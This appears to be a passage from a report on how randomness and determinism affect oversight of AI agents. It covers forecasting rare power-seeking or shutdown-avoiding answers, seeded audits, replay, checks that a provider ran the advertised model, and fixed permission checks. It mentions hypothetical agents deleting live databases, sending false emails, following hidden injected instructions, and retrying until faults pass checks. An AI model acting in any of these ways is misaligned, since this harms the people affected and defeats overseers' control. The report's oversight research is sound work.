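The method also works for a greedy model, which always takes its most likely action. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When there are two options, a greedy model takes the harmful one whenever that option's probability exceeds 50%, so they forecast how often instructions would raise the probability above 50%. They based these forecasts only on test sets in which no instructions had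 done so. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, whereas the simpler method was typically off by a factor of more than 10,000.

All these forecasts assume that the deployed model will receive the same kinds of queries as the test. Users may find new uses for a model, and people who want harmful answers may change their requests when the first ones fail. Because the line depends on only ten scores, an unusual test set can also make its slope badly wrong. The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, whereas popular models receive billions a day. The researchers suggest updating the forecast with queries from real use, which would add data and reflect changes in what people ask.

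## Predicting, replaying and checking a randomised agent

A failure rate describes many runs, but overseers may also have questions about a single run. Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI agent to pick 10% of claims for a human to check. The agent picks at random so that claimants can't tell which claims will be checked. The overseers may want to predict whether the agent will pick the next claim, know how likely it is to pick each claim, reproduce last month's picks, or confirm that the picks came from the model the agency approved. Deliberate randomness affects these aims differently.

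| Aim | Effect of deliberate randomness | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Prevents it for anyone without the seed | The seed and the agent's next input |
| Know the probabilities | Little harm | A log of the probabilities, or many runs |
| Reproduce a past run | No harm if the draws are seeded | The seed, the inputs, and matching software and hardware |
| Confirm which model produced an output | Little harm if the draws are seeded | The model's parameters, the seed and the output |

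Private randomness is worse because nobody can repeat the draws. Even an agency that switched off all deliberate randomness might fail to reproduce a run.

### Why answers vary with the randomness switched off

The variation that remains at temperature zero, called numerical nondeterminism, arises because the order of addition affects rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding them in order gives 100, because the total rounds back to 100 after each step. If the computer adds the two halves of the list separately, the first half rounds to 100, the second comes to 0.8, and their sum rounds to 101.

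On graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, the choice between such orders depends on how busy the chip is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine that splits a sum between two processing units when it handles a single request, to keep both busy. When it handles four requests, it gives each request's whole sum to one unit.

In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued that such switching is the main reason hosted models vary, because the load on a server keeps changing. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that servers without GPUs have the same problem. *DiFR* cites the company's test of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, which gave 80 different answers to one prompt sent 1,000 times under greedy decoding.

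The differences are largest in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a small rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows and the accuracy of the answers. Changing the number or version of the GPUs can also have this effect.

### What exact repetition costs

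The usual remedy is batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order however many requests arrive together. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts that Thinking Machines Lab used these routines to get identical outputs from the small model Qwen3-8B in 1,000 runs, with a slowdown of 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% after further engineering, and recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

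The slowdown can be much larger. Zhao and colleagues found that one step of text generation for 32 simultaneous requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard routines and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. Across their tests, batch-invariant routines cut the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%.

Two faster methods control the batches instead. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad every batch to the same size while the model generates answers, so the GPU always adds in the same order. The step then takes 32.6 milliseconds. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed and recomputes recent tokens in batches of a fixed size. It releases the tokens only if the two versions match, and otherwise corrects them. Operators can limit this check to requests that need it.

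A "deterministic" setting does not always produce deterministic results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define deterministic inference in *Vosti* as producing token scores that are identical to the last bit whenever the prompt and the sampler's starting state are the same. They tested the deterministic modes in two versions each of vLLM and SGLang, which are widely used programs for running language models. They varied the batch size, how the server divided a long prompt, and whether it reused earlier work. They also compared scores from generating text token by token with scores from reading the same text in bulk.

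With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four versions passed every test. With Gemma3-4B, all four failed some tests in every category, though a mismatch in the scores doesn't necessarily change the token the model picks. Qin and colleagues built a system that passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and used computer-checked proofs to verify its design. The system was slower than the default modes of both programs.

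These methods do not guarantee the same result on different hardware. In *EigenAI* (2026), all 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip matched exactly, but scores differed by about 10⁻⁷ between that chip and an older one. A repeatable answer can also be wrong. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an online service that always returns the same wrong answer.

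### A secret seed that an auditor can check

The benefits agency wants claimants to be unable to predict its picks and an auditor to be able to verify them. It can do both with seeded randomness:

1. Before the month begins, the agency generates a long random seed, keeps it secret and publishes its hash, a short code calculated from it. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the seed, or find another seed with the same hash.
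2. For each claim, the agency's software combines the seed with the claim's number to calculate a draw between 0 and 1. It picks the claim if the draw is below 0.1.
3. The software logs the claim number, the probability, the draw and the decision.
4. After the month ends, the agency gives the auditor the seed.
5. The auditor checks the seed against the published hash, recalculates every draw and compares the results with the log.

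Even if a claimant knows the method, the 10% rate and every past draw, his best guess is that his claim will not be selected, and that guess is right nine times in ten.

The published hash prevents the agency from choosing a convenient seed afterwards. Suppose an official wants to protect ten friends. A random seed spares all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so without the hash he would need to try only about three seeds on average. An official who knows the seed could still cheat by giving his friends claim numbers that the draw will spare. To stop this, the agency can number the claims first and then combine the seed with a public number that nobody could have known in advance, such as a lottery result. It also needs a new seed each month, since anyone who learns the old one could predict later draws.

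### Why the language model should not make the draw

Language models often fail to follow instructions such as "pick each claim with a probability of 10%", although using one would be simpler. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that a model's first answer resembles a step function of the requested probability, switching at some threshold from nearly always one answer to nearly always the other. An agent like this would pick almost none of the claims when asked for 10%, and a claimant who noticed could cheat safely.

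*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked for 200 separate coin flips chose heads 85% of the time. Spelling out the probabilities can make the bias worse. For a choice that should have split 70–30, the gap between the model's top two scores implied odds of about 670 to 1 when the prompt left out the probabilities, and about 2.5 million to 1 when it included them. Restoring the 70–30 split in the second case would require a sampling temperature of about 17, but the highest setting available was 2. In similar tests, a model told not to give its favourite answer followed the instruction but settled on a new favourite.

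*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) took 1,000 samples from each of 11 leading models for each of 15 distributions, and found that the models struggled to sample from them accurately. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) found the same problem in leading models. It proposes that the model first write a random-looking string and then use the string to work out its choice.

*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports more favourable results. Larger models were generally good at generating samples, and in some cases their samples matched the target distribution more closely than those of a true random sampler. For an inspector, though, too close a match is a weakness because it makes the samples easier to predict. Ten real coin flips give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time. If a model's lists of ten always contain exactly five, anyone who has seen the first nine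 flips can work out the tenth.

An agent that can run code can call a random number generator, but an auditor can check the result only if the agent records the seed. It is safer for the agency's own software to make the draw. The model can list the options and their probabilities, and the software can choose among them and log the choice.

### Replaying a language model's answers

A seed can also control how a language model samples tokens. In one common method, the server uses the seed to calculate a random number for every possible token. It multiplies each number by the temperature, adds the result to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. With the seed fixed, a model at temperature 1 is as repeatable as one at temperature 0, apart from numerical nondeterminism. LMSYS lets users supply a seed with each request, and *EigenAI* records the seed and sampling settings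 in a receipt that users can check.

*DiFR* uses shared seeds to test whether a provider ran the model it advertised. A checker feeds the provider's complete answer through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the seed would have selected at each position. Over 98% of tokens typically match. The match rate ranged from 95% to almost 100% among honest set-ups with different chips and software. With the wrong seed it was still 76–85%, because most tokens in ordinary text are so probable that almost any seed would select them.

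The 98% applies to single tokens, with the earlier text held fixed. If a model regenerated an answer from scratch, less than 98% of it could match, because one different token can change everything after it. If each token independently had a 2% chance of differing, a 200-token answer would match in full only about 2% of the time.

The checker therefore has to combine evidence from many tokens. After 300 tokens, *DiFR*'s method could almost perfectly detect a provider that had compressed the model's parameters to 4 bits to save money. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. With one model on mixed hardware, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1 to 1.1.

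Without a shared seed, the checker can only judge whether the answer was likely under the approved model. Detecting changes such as compression then takes roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples, and a dishonest provider can pass the test by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. Private randomness makes it harder to confirm which model produced an output. Even with a shared seed, the checker needs the model's parameters, so users cannot run this test on a closed model.

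Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, compared repeated complete answers from each of nine models at temperature zero. On a scale where 1 means every character matches, average scores ranged from 0.169 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Code and prose need different standards because a model can word the same idea in many ways. Zhou sets a pass mark of 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose.

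Both pass marks have problems. Zhou describes code as perfectly repeatable, but also reports that pairs of programs score either above 0.95 or below 0.5, so an honest model can fail. Answers from different models scored 0.114 on average across all tasks, which is above the pass mark for prose, so a substitute model could often pass. Zhou combines four measures of similarity to improve on this.

If a substitute passes 100 checks on randomly chosen prompts, Zhou calculates that we can be 99% confident it would fail on at most 4.5% of similar prompts. It could still misbehave on an input too rare to appear in the checks. In a chain of agents, replaying the second agent shows only that it handled its input as expected. If nobody can verify the first agent, that input may be false.

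To replay an agent that uses tools, an auditor also needs a record of each tool's responses. Huo and colleagues note that current testing frameworks give limited support for this.

### What a log of probabilities can show

Recording the agent's selection probabilities also helps overseers estimate how a different policy would have done. Suppose the benefits agent had a 0.1 probability of picking each of 1,000 claims. It picked 100, and human checkers found errors in five of them. Each checked claim represents ten claims, so it gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The agency can therefore estimate that checking all 1,000 claims would have found 5 × 10 = 50 errors.

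The general rule is to multiply each logged result by

(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability when the agent took it)

and average over the log. The answer is right on average, provided that the logged probabilities are correct and the agent had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take.

The weights matter most when the probabilities vary. Suppose the agent checks each suspicious claim with probability 1/2 and each ordinary claim with probability 1/10. It checks 100 of 200 suspicious claims and finds 60 errors, then checks 80 of 800 ordinary claims and finds four. The error rate among checked claims is 64 in 180, or 36%, which is too high because suspicious claims are over-represented. With weights of 2 and 10, the estimate is 60 × 2 + 4 × 10 = 160 errors in 1,000 claims, or 16%.

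This calculation cannot be done with a log from a deterministic agent. If the agent always picks claims above £1,000 and never smaller ones, the weight for a small claim would be 1/0. The log contains no checked small claims, so it cannot show what checking them would have found. The agency could assume that small claims resemble large ones, but it could not test that assumption from the log.

Estimates based on rare actions are noisy. In the first example, chance could easily move the estimate by 20 errors either way, because each error found counts as ten. Weights also multiply over a series of choices, so a run of five actions with a weight of 10 each would count 100,000 times. The estimate also doesn't account for changes in people's behaviour. For example, claimants who know that the agency checks everything may make fewer false claims.

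The probability that a language model will take a given action is hard to measure, because the model can express the same action in many different ways. Overseers can avoid this problem by having separate software choose from a list of actions and log the probabilities. They should leave dangerous actions off the list, since better data would not justify trying them.

### When people need to predict the agent

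A log that an auditor can check later does not help someone who has to react now. Suppose a delivery robot and a nurse meet in a hospital corridor, and they collide if both move to the same side. If the robot flips a fair coin to choose a side, they collide half the time whatever she does. If it always keeps to its right, she can keep to hers and they never collide. Random inspection works against people who would exploit knowing when inspections happen, but the nurse would use a prediction of the robot's movement to avoid an accident.

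A deterministic robot can still be unpredictable. If its choice depends on tiny details of its camera image, engineers may be able to reproduce the choice later, but the nurse cannot anticipate it. To do that, she needs the robot to follow a simple rule that she knows.

Developers can encourage a reinforcement learning agent to behave predictably by penalising entropy, the measure of randomness behind the neutrality score, in the agent's reward. If both sides of the corridor are equally quick, an ordinary reward gives the robot no reason to settle on one, but even a small entropy penalty does. Some common training methods instead reward entropy to encourage exploration, so the finished agent may keep varying its actions for no useful reason. But if an entropy penalty also covers unpredictable events around the robot, the robot may learn to take long detours to avoid people.

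Repeatability also matters for certification. DO-178B, a 1992 standard for aviation software that DO-178C has since replaced, let developers rely on a software tool in place of a required check only if the tool was deterministic, which it defined as producing the same output for the same input in the same environment. The rule applied to development tools, not to onboard software. IEC 62304, a standard for medical device software, requires manufacturers to keep enough records for someone to repeat their tests. A seeded agent could in principle meet both requirements if certifiers accepted the seed as part of the input, though numerical nondeterminism could still make its outputs differ between runs.

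### Fixed checks around a varying model

Developers can also let a model vary while placing fixed limits on what its output can do. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes this for software development. Before a run, developers set the conditions a change must meet, such as passing certain tests and leaving certain files alone. The model can then work in any way its permissions allow. A fixed check, which may include human approval, compares the result with the conditions, and only a result that passes becomes part of the official software.

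Permission checks do the same for individual actions. When an agent asks to use a tool, fixed code compares the request with a set of rules and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Zhou adds a check on the tools themselves, so that an agent loses access if its tools no longer match the set a person approved. In a test with five agents, these checks and their record-keeping took about 10 milliseconds of a 60-second task.

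If every action goes through a correctly coded check, no action can break a written rule, whatever the model's random draws. For example, a fixed ban on deleting a live database blocks the attempt even if the model makes it only once in 10,000 runs. Checks can also make an agent more consistent. Mandl and colleagues cite experiments by Dhage in which forcing the choice of tool, or checking only the output, had mixed effects on repeatability, but adding a check on the format of the agent's plan before it used any tools made most set-ups fully reproducible.

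The rules cover only what the people who wrote them anticipated. An agent with permission to send emails can still send a false one, and two runs can produce different results that both pass. A check at the end of a task comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, so Mandl and colleagues recommend checking such actions before they happen. Zhou's system blocked unauthorised changes to an agent's tools, but when attackers hid instructions in data the agent read, the system could only help investigators trace the attack afterwards.

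Letting an agent retry until its result passes a check can increase the number of faulty results that get through. Suppose half of its attempts are good, 40% have faults that the check catches, and 10% have faults that it misses. With unlimited retries, 10 of every 60 accepted results are faulty, so about 17% of tasks end with a faulty result. If the agent gets one attempt and a person takes over the rejected tasks, the figure is 10%.
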